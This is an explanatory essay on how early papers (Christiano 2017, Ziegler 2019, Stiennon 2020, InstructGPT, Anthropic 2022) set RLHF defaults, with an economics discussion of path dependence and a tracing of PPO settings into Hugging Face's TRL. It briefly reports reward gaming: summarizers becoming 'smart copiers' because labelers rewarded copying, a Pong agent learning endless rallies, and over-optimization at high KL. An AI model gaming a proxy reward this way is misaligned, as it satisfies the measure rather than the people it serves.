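# How a few early papers set the defaults for training language models on human preferences

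## The training method and the papers it came from

A large language model starts as a network that learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a huge body of text, mostly from the web. At that point it continues the text it is given rather than answering it. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. When prompted with the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model supplies the right name and then continues into gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Preference training, better known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), means training a language model to produce outputs that people, or a model of people's judgments, prefer. It is now one part of post-training, which covers all training after the first pass over web text and also includes newer methods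 such as reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

Five papers that appeared between 2017 and 2022 shaped the method. Four came from OpenAI, the earliest of them jointly with DeepMind, and one came from Anthropic. Later work adopted much of their recipe, including its numerical settings, its arrangement of networks and its test tasks. The recipe can work even if nobody had a good reason for some of its parts. Checking whether they did requires knowing what the parts are and which paper contributed each one.

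### One prompt through the three stages

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) includes a short Reddit post by a 20-year-old man who has his first proper date the next day, with a girl he met at a festival. They will cycle half an hour to the beach, and he is nervous and wants tips. The model's task is to summarize the post in fewer than 48 tokens.

**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** is training on example answers, before any preference data is used. Stiennon's team took a pretrained model and trained it on Reddit posts followed by the summaries that the posters themselves had written. As in pretraining, the procedure raises the probability of each token the human wrote. After this stage, the team's model with 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) summarized the beach post as a date with a girl the poster met a few days ago, plus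 the question of what to bring and do. The summary is adequate but leaves out that this is his first date. The team points out that the training objective does not distinguish an important error, such as an invented fact, from a harmless choice between synonyms, and that it pushes the model toward bad examples as well as good ones.

**Reward modeling** replaces examples with comparisons. A paid labeler reads the post and two candidate summaries and picks the better one. The researchers then fit a reward model, a network that takes in a post and a summary and puts out a single number. In Stiennon's version it is the SFT model with a new final layer. For each comparison, training reduces this quantity:

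loss = −log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) )

Here r is the reward model's score, log is the natural logarithm, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Applying σ to the gap between two summaries' scores gives the predicted probability that a person will prefer the first summary.

Suppose a labeler prefers a summary that mentions the first date to one that omits it, but an early version of the reward model gives the preferred summary 0.2 and the other 1.2. The gap is −1, the predicted probability of the labeler's choice is 0.27, and the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the network so that the first score rises and the second falls. At a gap of +1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31; at +3, they are 0.95 and 0.05. The strength of the adjustment equals one minus the predicted probability, so it drops from 0.73 to 0.27 to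 0.05 across these three gaps. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore have almost no further influence. Only the gap enters the formula, so adding 10 to every score would not change the loss. Because the scores have no natural zero, Stiennon's team shifted them after training so that the human-written summaries averaged 0.

**Reinforcement learning** then uses the reward model to train the policy, which is the language model treated as a rule for choosing the next token. The policy starts as a copy of the SFT model. It generates a summary of the beach post, and the reward model scores the finished text. The procedure then subtracts a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a frozen copy of the SFT model. An algorithm updates the policy to make high-scoring summaries more likely, and the cycle repeats over many posts. Labelers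 don't read these summaries as they are generated, because the reward model scores them instead.

At the end of this stage, the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summary said that the poster was going on a first-ever date tomorrow, cycling to the beach, felt nervous and excited, and wanted tips. This summary is both fuller and longer, and length matters when interpreting the overall results. Stiennon's team estimates that it explains about a third of the gap in labelers' preferences between SFT and preference training at this model size.

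### PPO in outline

The last stage changes the policy using proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues developed at OpenAI for general reinforcement learning and described in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO addresses two difficulties.

A summary consists of dozens of token choices but receives only one score, when it is complete, so the algorithm has to estimate which choices helped. It uses the advantage, which is how much better a choice turned out than a baseline expectation. In PPO, that expectation usually comes from a second network, the critic. The update is meant to make tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable.

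The other difficulty is deciding how much to change the policy on each batch of summaries. Generating text takes a lot of compute, so it helps to take several training steps on each batch. Schulman's team found that with the plain version of the method, repeated steps on the same data often changed the policy so much that they ruined it. PPO compares each token's new probability with the probability it had when the policy generated the batch, and gives no credit for changes beyond a fixed band. Suppose the band is 20 percent and a token had probability 0.10. If its advantage is positive, the objective improves as the probability rises to 0.12 and gains nothing after that. If the advantage is negative, the gain stops at 0.08. The limit doesn't apply when an update has moved a probability the wrong way, so the full incentive to correct it remains. After a few passes, the algorithm discards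 the batch and generates a new one.

PPO's band and the KL penalty are easy to confuse because both restrain the policy. The band limits how far the policy moves in one round of updates, while the KL penalty penalizes its total drift from the SFT model, which could become large through many small steps that the band allows.

Schulman and colleagues tested the idea on simulated robots and Atari games, with no experiments on text. They scaled the scores on seven robot tasks so that 0 was the result of a random policy and 1 was the best result on each task. The best banded version averaged 0.82, and the version without any restraint averaged −0.39.

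### From simulated robots to assistants

The comparison method started in the same setting. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train agents on tasks where a person can recognize good behavior but cannot easily demonstrate it or write a formula for it. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and chose the better one. The team trained a reward model on these choices while the agent learned from that model's rewards. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons brought the agents close to the performance they reached with the true reward. On seven Atari games, 5,500 comparisons gave more mixed results. The team also trained a one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took under an hour of human time. The robots learned with an algorithm older than PPO, trust region policy optimization,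 and the game players with advantage actor-critic. None of the experiments involved a language model.

The later papers took their pairwise loss from "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017), which based it on a 1952 statistical model by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. The 2017 paper likens its scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. It credits Riad Akrour and coworkers for the general approach of learning a reward from comparisons, and a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli for the comparison of short clips. Its stated contribution is using the approach at a larger scale. The method also assumes that labelers answer at random 10 percent of the time, an assumption that is absent from the loss formulas in the 2020 paper and its successor at OpenAI.

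They found that agents sometimes learned odd behavior when the reward model was trained only on comparisons from the beginning of training. In Pong, one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. They concluded that human feedback should continue throughout training. Later teams differed on whether to collect data this way.

A year later, in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) added an imitation step at the start of training. The agent first copied human demonstrations, then improved on them with a learned reward. SFT and reinforcement learning now follow the same order.

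Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues brought the method to language in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They trained the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year, on four tasks: continuing a passage with positive sentiment, continuing it with vivid physical description, summarizing news articles, and summarizing Reddit posts. They cite Christiano's paper for the use of comparisons and work by Natasha Jaques and coworkers for the KL penalty, and they optimized with PPO. Their labelers chose the best of four texts, so the loss uses a probability distribution over four options. With two options, it reduces to the pairwise formula.

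For the style tasks, 5,000 comparisons were enough, and people preferred the tuned model to the untuned one 86 percent of the time. Summarization went less well, because after 60,000 comparisons the models had become what the authors call "smart copiers", copying whole sentences from the source. Labelers still preferred these summaries to the human-written ones. The authors suspected that labelers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy, in which case the models had learned to copy because labelers rewarded it.

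Stiennon and colleagues describe their approach as similar to Ziegler's. They kept PPO, the KL penalty and the Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset), but they used larger models, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, and they trained their labelers and monitored them closely. They also collected comparisons in large batches between rounds of training, whereas Ziegler's team had gathered them continuously for summarization. Labelers now compared two summaries instead of choosing among four. They preferred the smaller model's summaries to the human-written ones 61 percent of the time, against 43 percent for an SFT model ten times as large. This is strong evidence that the full method beats imitation on this task. It doesn't show how much each change contributed, and the team notes that they could not afford to train the obvious control, an SFT model with an equivalent amount of high-quality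 human demonstrations.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method beyond summarization. Its models, which OpenAI called InstructGPT, were versions of GPT-3 with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. The prompts came mostly from OpenAI's customers, and only about 4 percent asked for a summary. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked between four and nine model outputs per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs for the same pairwise loss. Labelers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues write that their method follows Ziegler and Stiennon, and that the reinforcement learning stage follows Stiennon "once again". They added some ordinary pretraining to that stage to stop the model from getting worse at standard language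 tests. Lambert treats InstructGPT as the canonical three-stage recipe, and quotes OpenAI's announcement that ChatGPT used the same methods with slight differences in data collection.

Anthropic's version followed within weeks. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, for open-ended conversation. Crowdworkers chatted with the models and chose between two replies at each turn, picking the more helpful one in some conversations and the more harmful one in others to expose bad behavior. The team retrained its reward models and policies roughly weekly on fresh comparisons, which was closer to Christiano's practice than to Stiennon's. The policy started from a model trained to behave as if a prompt full of good example dialogues preceded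 every conversation. There was no SFT stage on human-written answers, so even the founding papers did not all use the three-stage form. The team says the other two stages follow Stiennon, with PPO and a KL penalty. A score gap of 1 again corresponds to about 174 Elo points, or the 73 percent win rate in the worked example above.

The papers overlap in people as much as in methods. Paul Christiano is an author on all four OpenAI papers. Dario Amodei is on the first three and on Anthropic's, and Tom Brown is on the first two and on Anthropic's. Christiano and his colleagues were spread across OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain in 2017, but six of the nine people on the 2020 paper had already worked on Ziegler's, and four of those nine went on to InstructGPT. John Schulman, the lead author of PPO, is also an InstructGPT author. Amanda Askell, who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, is on both 2022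 papers, and Anthropic's team thanks Christiano, Jan Leike, Jeff Wu and Jacob Hilton, all InstructGPT authors, for comments on its draft. Given this overlap, the five papers are better read as one line of work than as five independent endorsements of related methods. A choice could survive from one paper to the next because the same people already knew how to make it run.

In the Anthropic paper, Bai and colleagues use reinforcement learning to maximize the reward model's raw score, though they write that there is "no good reason" to use it. The score is built to predict preferences, and nothing in the theory requires reinforcement learning to maximize it. They expect that an alternative, such as penalizing very bad answers more heavily, might work better. They use the raw score because earlier work such as Stiennon's did and they wanted to keep things simple.

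## What path dependence means, and what would show it

Anthropic's team kept the raw reward score partly because earlier papers had used it. Choices like this easily become defaults, which people use unless they deliberately change them. Economists call a choice path dependent when early events help explain it, alongside its present merits. Since the 1980s they have argued about how often this happens and whether it does harm, with much of the debate focused on the layout of typewriter keyboards.

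### The keyboard and the urn

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, calls a sequence of changes path dependent when events far in the past, including accidents, can strongly influence where it ends up. Christopher Latham Sholes spent six years from 1867 improving a typewriter, and rearranged its keys so that the typebars would jam less often. The arms maker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873, and its mechanics finished the QWERTY layout. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival makers were selling designs with no typebars to jam, some with a keyboard that put DHIATENSOR in the home row. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of those machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

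David traces this to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and used Remington's keyboard from the start. A typist's skill and an employer's machine had to match. Each new QWERTY typist made a QWERTY machine more useful, and each new machine made the skill more worth learning. Manufacturers could change a layout much more cheaply than typists could relearn one, so they adapted their machines to the typists. David calls these conditions technical interrelatedness, economies of scale and quasi-irreversibility. Railways show the same features. According to *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry on the economic history site EH.net, a track gauge outlives any piece of equipment that uses it, and new lines nearly always match their neighbors even when engineers favor another width.

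David compares the process to drawing from an urn that starts with one red and one blue ball. Each ball is drawn at random and put back with another of the same color. Early draws matter most because the urn holds few balls at that point. If the first three draws are red, the urn holds four red balls and one blue, and the expected long-run share of red has risen from 50 to 80 percent. Three red draws from an urn that starts with 50 balls of each color would raise it to only 51.5 percent.

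In this simple urn, the share eventually settles, but it can settle at any value. With stronger feedback, one option ends up with nearly the whole share, as the economist W. Brian Arthur showed in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), which models people choosing between two technologies. To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose that 1,000 research groups choose, one after another, between code libraries A and B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. A group gets 10 points from its favorite or 6 from the other, plus 1 point for every earlier group that chose the same library, since more users find more bugs.

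At first each group picks its favorite, and the lead moves up and down as in a series of coin tosses. Once either library leads by 5, which takes 25 groups on average, the bonus outweighs everyone's taste and all later groups pick the leader. If the count then stands at 15 to 10, the leader finishes with 990 of the 1,000 groups. Neither library is better, so each begins with a 50 percent chance of winning. If the first three groups all prefer A, its chance rises to 80 percent. Without the bonus, the order of the groups would make no difference, and each library would end up with about half.

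Lock-in occurs when small improvements to the losing option no longer change what people choose. When A leads B by 990 to 10, a newcomer who prefers B would get 996 points from A and 20 from B.

### Whether anyone made a mistake

None of this shows that the winner is the wrong choice. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, who doubt that markets often get stuck with bad technology, distinguish three kinds of path dependence in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995). First-degree path dependence is persistence that does no harm, such as parting one's hair on the left for life after an early whim. In the second degree, the choice turns out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time. In the third degree, a better and feasible alternative was known, or is known now, and people still fail to take it. Only the third kind is an avoidable error. They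 complain that writers establish the first two kinds, which are very common, and then treat the third as equally plausible.

Liebowitz and Margolis classify David's keyboard story as third-degree path dependence. David had repeated a finding from US Navy experiments in the 1940s that retraining typists on the rival Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days. If that were right, employers had been passing up an easy profit for decades. Liebowitz and Margolis cite their 1990 study, which disputes that history. *Typing Errors*, a 1996 article in Reason magazine on the same dispute, groups the keyboard story with the claim that Eskimos have hundreds of words for snow, as a false story that persists despite being corrected.

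Liebowitz and Margolis's theoretical objection concerns what adopters know. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, argues that random events can lock an economy into a technology that isn't necessarily efficient. In one of his examples, the first adopter gets a payoff of 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B, so everyone picks A, although B has the higher payoff once enough people use it. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that adopters who know the whole payoff schedule can expect B to win, and choose it. If nobody knows the schedule, the error is at most second-degree. An avoidable error requires someone who knows that B is better but can't profit from that knowledge, for instance by buying the rights to B and subsidizing its first users.

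Sony's Betamax video recorder went on sale in 1975 and had almost no competition in the American market for nearly two years. VHS, which could record for longer, outsold it within months of reaching American shops in 1977. A head start therefore doesn't guarantee lock-in, at least when the rival has a visible advantage and wealthy backers.

David (1997), in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, calls the three-degree scheme of limited use for studying history and misleading for policy. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, defines path dependence as a property of contingent, irreversible processes, without mentioning efficiency. That definition is enough for asking why a training setting persists, but the three degrees are useful for asking whether anyone should regret it.

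Ownership, the remedy that Liebowitz and Margolis rely on, works less well for published research. Nobody owns a value for the KL penalty's strength, so nobody can recover the cost of persuading other teams to change it. A company that finds a better value can still profit by using it privately. A default could therefore survive in published papers after the leading labs have dropped it.

### Telling it apart from its lookalikes

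Wide use of a setting is poor evidence of path dependence, because a good setting can spread on its merits. If teams that hadn't read each other's work chose the same setting, merit would be the more likely explanation. The five founding papers can't provide evidence of such independent choices because they share so many authors.

Some inherited choices are harmless conventions. In Arthur's example, the first drivers on an island happen to settle which side of the road everyone uses. History explains the outcome, so this is first-degree path dependence, but the other side might have worked just as well. The zero point of the reward model's scores in the 2020 summarization paper is similar, since moving it would not change the ranking of the summaries.

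A setting that nobody has tested may be inferior, or it may be the best value available. Researchers have re-examined a choice only when a published experiment varies it while holding the rest of the recipe fixed. Until then, calling it a mistake is a guess. A team with enough compute can rerun a training process with a different number, which nobody can do with the history of the keyboard in the 1890s.

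Sara Hooker's 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* is the nearest application of these ideas to machine learning. Hooker uses the phrase for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Ideas that run badly on the available chips can be mistaken for bad ideas. Her main example is deep neural networks. Researchers had the central training algorithm by the 1980s, but the approach took off only after they repurposed video-game graphics chips.

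For preference training, shared code could play a similar role, because trying a ready-made method takes much less work than building one. The analogy is weaker for a single numerical setting, which takes one line to change. But finding out whether the change helped can take several training runs and a new round of judgments, and the team loses a direct comparison with earlier results.

Four tests follow from all this:

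- Can the copying be traced? Citations, shared code and unusual numbers that recur exactly all count. The best evidence is an admission, such as the InstructGPT team's remark that it chose a reward model's starting point "for historical reasons".
- Was the evidence for the first choice weak or local? Local evidence comes from one model, one task or one dataset. A setting that won a broad comparison deserves its place, however many people copied it afterward.
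- Did a workable alternative exist? If people knew of a better one at the time, or know of one now that would repay the cost of switching, the error is avoidable. If it became visible only later, and switching would now cost more than it gains, the path dependence is second-degree.
- Was switching costly? The cost may be in new code, in retuning other settings or in lost comparability. If switching was cheap and people still stayed, the default may be good enough, or perhaps nobody looked.

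A choice is inherited if later work can be shown to have copied it and the original evidence for it was thin. It is locked in only if there is also a workable alternative and switching to it would be difficult or expensive. Even then, only an experiment can show how much a better choice would improve results.

### Would preference training have arisen anyway?

The tests are hardest to apply to preference training as a whole. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations. Several steps depended on particular people. Christiano considered starting with simulated feedback, until Dario Amodei, then his manager, convinced him to go straight to human judgments. A trial with language models in mid-2017 didn't look promising enough to scale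 up. Geoffrey Irving later built the team that finished the 2019 language paper, and Christiano took over when Irving left for DeepMind.

Christiano thinks RLHF was coming sooner or later, however accidental this history sounds, because it would have become commercially worthwhile. In the comments, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed about how much the early work changed. He put ChatGPT's effect at roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI and credited most of its success to RLHF. He argued that if RLHF was bound to arrive, other labs focused on capabilities should have been building it too. The only other lab he counted as doing so was Anthropic, which he set aside because it employed many of the same people.

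Christiano gave the example of John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman already worked on reinforcement learning, and Christiano thought he would have done this "or something else equally good". Habryka found the example unconvincing because Schulman also cared about safety, and he asked for examples of teams outside Christiano's influence. Christiano described a lasting difference between them, in that he gives more weight to fundamentals while Habryka sees events as "more contingent and random".

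Habryka has a good point on the tracing test. The overlap of authors supports his treatment of Anthropic, and it extends to DeepMind. Irving was an author of the September 2022 paper on Sparrow, a DeepMind dialogue model that also learned from human preferences. But both ingredients, learning from comparisons and the KL penalty, came from groups outside Christiano's team, which makes it more likely that someone would have combined them.

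The original evidence was strong for summarization but incomplete, because the 2020 team could not afford its control with high-quality demonstrations.

Christiano and Habryka disagree most about the alternative to RLHF, supervised training on good dialogues. Christiano thinks it would have given ChatGPT a very similar effect. He cites a modest difference between two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, which had supervised tuning, and text-davinci-003, which had RLHF. Habryka expected good dialogues to be much harder to produce and to give developers less control over what a chatbot says. He later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which behaved far worse than ChatGPT and which the commenter Gwern guessed had not had RLHF. Another commenter blamed poor training, saying that supervised learning on highly rated data could do much better. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the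 training method, because the two OpenAI models may also have differed in their training data, and Sydney drew on web searches, which users were trying to manipulate.

The success of RLHF needs more explanation from history if Christiano is right that imitation works nearly as well, because a workable alternative existed. If Habryka is right that RLHF was much better, its merits explain more of its success, and other labs had a stronger reason to find it eventually.

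The difficulty of switching methods explains little about the origin, because other labs had no comparable system to abandon. It could matter later, once a lab had built its code and data collection around the method. Christiano's view seems right about the general idea, and Habryka's about the timing. Even Christiano allows that early work may have influenced the form the idea took. He claims that one benefit of starting early was that it pushed people toward "something cleaner and more flexible rather than something more hacky".

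## How numerical settings passed from papers into shared code

Numerical settings are easy to trace. When a value as unusual as 0.0000141 appears in a paper, then in a library, then in a later paper, someone has almost certainly copied it.

### Five settings in four papers

Before the reinforcement learning stage starts, researchers must choose a learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the policy's parameters. A rate that is too high makes training unstable, and one that is too low wastes compute. Researchers write small rates in shorthand, such as 1.41e-5 for 0.0000141. They also choose a batch size (how many texts the policy writes before each round of updates) and a number of PPO epochs (how many times the algorithm works through those texts before discarding them).

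The clip range is the width of PPO's band, so 0.2 means 20 percent. The discount sets how much less a later reward counts. With a discount of 0.99, the score at the end of a 48-token summary would count for about 62 percent of its value at the first token. With a discount of 1, it counts in full at every token.

The four founding papers on language models used these values:

| Setting | Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | InstructGPT, 2022 | Anthropic, 2022 |
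|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy learning rate | 1.41e-5 for style tasks, 7.07e-6 for summarization | 1.5e-5 for the 1.3B model, 7e-6 for the 6.7B model | chosen from 2.55e-6 to 2.55e-5 for 1.3B and 6B; from 2.55e-6 and 3.74e-6 for 175B | one hundredth of the pretraining rate |
| Batch size | 1,024 for style tasks, 512 for summarization | 512 for 1.3B, 256 for 6.7B | 512, in eight groups of 64 | not listed |
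| PPO epochs per batch | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1, 2 or 4, depending on the experiment |
| Clip range | the PPO code's default | not listed | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Discount | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The discount is the only setting on which all four clearly agree, and there are good reasons to set it to 1. The reward model scores the whole text, so there is no benefit in discounting that score for earlier words. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) adds that with a discount of 1, the expected KL penalties on the individual tokens sum to exactly the penalty on the whole text, so it makes no difference whether the action is a single token or the complete answer. A team could therefore easily have chosen 1 without reading Ziegler's paper.

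The clip range of 0.2 goes back to the 2017 PPO experiments on simulated robots, where it scored best. Ziegler's team took its PPO code from OpenAI's existing collection of reinforcement learning programs and kept "default values for the other parameters", including the clip range. The InstructGPT team also used 0.2. Anthropic's team lists 0.2 among the values it chose after "a variety of hyperparameter scans", but doesn't say whether it tried other clip ranges. The robot results are therefore the only clear evidence for 0.2 in the founding papers.

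The papers differ most visibly in the number of PPO epochs, or passes through each batch of texts. Ziegler's and Stiennon's teams used four, and the InstructGPT team used one. InstructGPT still made more updates per batch than Ziegler's team, because its code split the 512 texts into eight groups and updated the policy after each group. Ziegler's code made four updates, each on the full batch. Over a whole run, Ziegler's style models went through about 7,800 updates on 2 million texts, and the InstructGPT models went through about 4,000 updates on 256,000 texts.

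Reusing texts reduces the need to generate new ones, but the later passes train the policy on text that an older version of it wrote. Anthropic's team reports that more passes typically made training more stable. It used one pass for its comparison of model sizes, two for its robustness studies and four for its final models. A reader could cite the founding papers in support of one pass or several, but Anthropic's team gives no figures for the effect on stability, and the InstructGPT team gives no reason for preferring one pass.

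### How the teams found their values

Ziegler's team describes a search over eight learning rates for the supervised baselines, but doesn't describe one for the policy. The policy's two rates, 1.41e-5 and 7.07e-6, suggest some kind of grid, because they are what someone would get by multiplying and dividing 1e-5 by the square root of 2. This is a guess from the arithmetic. The team used the lower rate, half the other, for summarization, where it also halved the batch size.

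Stiennon and colleagues are more open about basing their learning rates on "small amounts of experimentation and rough model size extrapolation". They searched much harder for the reward model, trying at least seven learning rates and between three and ten random seeds (the starting numbers that determine the order of the data and the initial weights). The amount of computation may explain the difference, because a reward model needs only one pass over existing comparisons, while each PPO run must generate a million summaries.

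"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" (2020) used learning rates of 1.5e-5 and 7e-6, close to the 1.41e-5 and 7.07e-6 that Ziegler's team used in 2019. Ziegler's teamLused the lower rate for summarization, whereas the 2020 team trained every model to summarize and used the lower rate for the larger one. The 1.3-billion-parameter model was therefore trained at about twice the learning rate that Ziegler's team had used for the same task and batch size with a smaller model. Perhaps the 2020 team started from the old values and adjusted them, or perhaps rates of this size worked. Because the two teams overlapped heavily, the resemblance isn't independent evidence for either value.

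The InstructGPT team did much more testing. For its two smaller model sizes, it tried learning rates across a tenfold range and used human ratings to choose among the resulting models. When the team didn't mix ordinary pretraining data into this stage, every run with a rate above 8.05e-6 diverged (training broke down). With the data mixed in, the choice of rate mattered less. The team had the resources to try only two rates for the 175-billion-parameter model.

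It also compared five batch sizes on the smallest model, and people rated the results from 512 best. Within the batch, groups of 32 worked slightly better than groups of 64, but the team used 64 because it kept the graphics processors busier, so anyone who copied that setting was copying a choice made to suit OpenAI's hardware.

Both Ziegler's 1.41e-5 and Stiennon's 1.5e-5 are well above the learning rate at which the InstructGPT runs broke down. The earlier values weren't necessarily wrong, because a workable learning rate depends on the model, batch size and schedule. The models, prompts, reward models and schedules all differed. Ziegler's code lowered the learning rate steadily to zero over the run, so the average was about half the stated value, while InstructGPT raised it to its peak over the first ten rounds and then held it there.

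Anthropic's team avoided part of this problem by setting the learning rate to one hundredth of the pretraining rate instead of giving a fixed number. This rule adjusts to each model, but it is awkward as a library default because the library would need to know what learning rate somebody else had used in pretraining. The team calls its scans "rudimentary" and says it had little experience applying reinforcement learning to large language models.

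The best-documented search for a learning rate was thus OpenAI's in 2022. The value that spread through shared code was from 2019.

### From a GPT-2 experiment to a library default

Most researchers use existing code for PPO, and many use TRL (Transformer Reinforcement Learning), an open-source library from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and maintains widely used machine learning code. Its developers date the library to 2020, the year after Ziegler's paper.

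A copy of the library's settings file, Hugging Face's *ppo_config.py*, sets the default learning rate to 1.41e-5, describes it as "Adam learning rate" and gives no source. The file also turns on adaptive control of the KL penalty by default, another feature of Ziegler's code. An example in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* for version 0.11.4 uses the same rate for a model from the GPT-2 family that Ziegler's team had trained. The library's PPO page, *PPO Trainer*, lists OpenAI's 2019 code first among four references. That reference and the three-digit match are strong evidence that the rate was copied from OpenAI's code. It entered the library between 2020 and version 0.11.4.

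Ziegler's team had used a learning rate of 1.41e-5 to train a 774-million-parameter model to continue book excerpts in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. Each excerpt was 32 to 64 tokens long, each continuation was 24 tokens, and each batch held 1,024 texts. For summarization, the team used half that rate. TRL's default was 1.41e-5, without the conditions the team had chosen it for. A TRL user who trained a model on summaries without changing the learning rate therefore got the value that Ziegler's team had chosen for short stretches of fiction.

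Programmers usually choose defaults this way, and the practice is reasonable. A program needs some starting number, and one from a working system is better than an arbitrary one. But a settings file doesn't show whether a number performed best in a broad comparison or came from a single experiment.

OpenAI's recipe also reached other teams outside TRL. *Implementing RLHF*, a tutorial from Weights & Biases, which makes tools for tracking experiments, shows readers how to recreate the 2020 summarization results with a different library, trlX. OpenRLHF and verl are also libraries for this kind of training, but the match in TRL isn't evidence of where their defaults came from.

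### The same number under a different optimizer

Copying a setting exactly doesn't guarantee the same training. For Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), Shengyi Huang, Tianlin Liu and Leandro von Werra rebuilt OpenAI's 2019 code and compared the two versions step by step. Huang and von Werra also helped write TRL, the library that distributed the original's settings.

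The original code was hard to run because OpenAI had written it for an old version of TensorFlow, Google's machine learning framework, and some of the original data was corrupted or lost. The team found only one type of rentable machine that could run it, at about $31 an hour. Their new version, written in another framework, PyTorch, produced almost the same learning curves as OpenAI's on the two style tasks.

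To do this, the team had to reproduce many details that are hard to work out from the papers. For example, the code rescales rewards within each group of texts before computing the updates. It also keeps generating tokens after the model signals the end of its text, until it reaches a fixed length. Stiennon's paper omits a square root that the code includes in the formula for the reward model's starting weights. The team also suspected a bug in the way the 2019 code shuffles its data. Another team that copied the code would get all these details, including the suspected bug, without making the choices that working from the paper would require.

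The most surprising difference was in Adam, the standard algorithm for turning gradients into updates. A gradient shows, for each parameter, which direction improves the objective and how steeply. Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's gradients and another of their squares, then divides the first by the square root of the second, so that parameters with small gradients still move a useful distance. A small constant called epsilon stops the division from blowing up when the gradients are close to zero. Both averages start at zero, so Adam scales them up early in training to compensate. PyTorch and TensorFlow add epsilon at different points in that correction:

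PyTorch: step = learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

TensorFlow: step = learning rate × m / (√v + ε / √(1 − β₂ᵗ))

Here m and v are the two averages after correction, t is the number of updates so far, and β₂ controls how slowly old gradients fade from the average of squares. With the common value β₂ = 0.999, epsilon has about 32 times as much effect in TensorFlow's version on the first update, three times as much on the hundredth and 1.3 times as much on the thousandth. The difference between the two versions then continues to shrink toward zero.

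If epsilon is 0.00001 and a parameter's first gradient is 0.0001, PyTorch moves the parameter by 91 percent of the learning rate and TensorFlow moves it by 24 percent. If the gradient is 0.01, the figures are 99.9 and 97 percent, so the choice of framework hardly matters. The difference affects parameters with small gradients near the start of training.

The Hugging Face team fed OpenAI's recorded texts and rewards to both versions and measured the policy after two epochs. The approximate KL, a quick estimate of how far the policy had moved, was 0.0024 with PyTorch's Adam, about six times the 0.00037 in OpenAI's code. With PyTorch's Adam, PPO's band also cut off updates 4.4 times as often, and the largest increase in any token's probability was 81 percent instead of 23 percent. When the team rewrote Adam in PyTorch to follow TensorFlow's formula, the approximate KL fell to 0.00037 and the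 largest increase to 25 percent. Nothing else changed, so this is good evidence that the placement of epsilon caused the difference.

The practical effect depended on the model. With the smallest GPT-2, both versions of Adam performed about equally well. With GPT-2 XL, the largest, PyTorch's version produced larger early updates, and in one sentiment run the KL divergence from the original model reached 17.5, which the team read as a sign of over-optimization. Such updates can also distort later training because they raise the KL penalty in the next round.

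TRL users got Ziegler's learning rate to three digits. But TRL runs on PyTorch, so unless they also changed the optimizer, their training started more aggressively than Ziegler's team had tested. Even the narrow evidence from 2019 therefore applies to them only loosely.

The team could not reproduce the 2019 summarization results. Each run took almost four days, or nearly $3,000 at the machine's hourly price. The reward went up, but the models didn't become the "smart copiers" that Ziegler's team had described, and the sample outputs showed the policy overfitting.

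### Reproducing the summarization results

Five months later, a larger group, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), returned to the 2020 paper's summarization task in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. They built the whole pipeline from scratch on the TL;DR posts, using Pythia, a family of open models in many sizes. They documented more than 20 implementation details and trained with four random seeds, reporting the failed runs as well.

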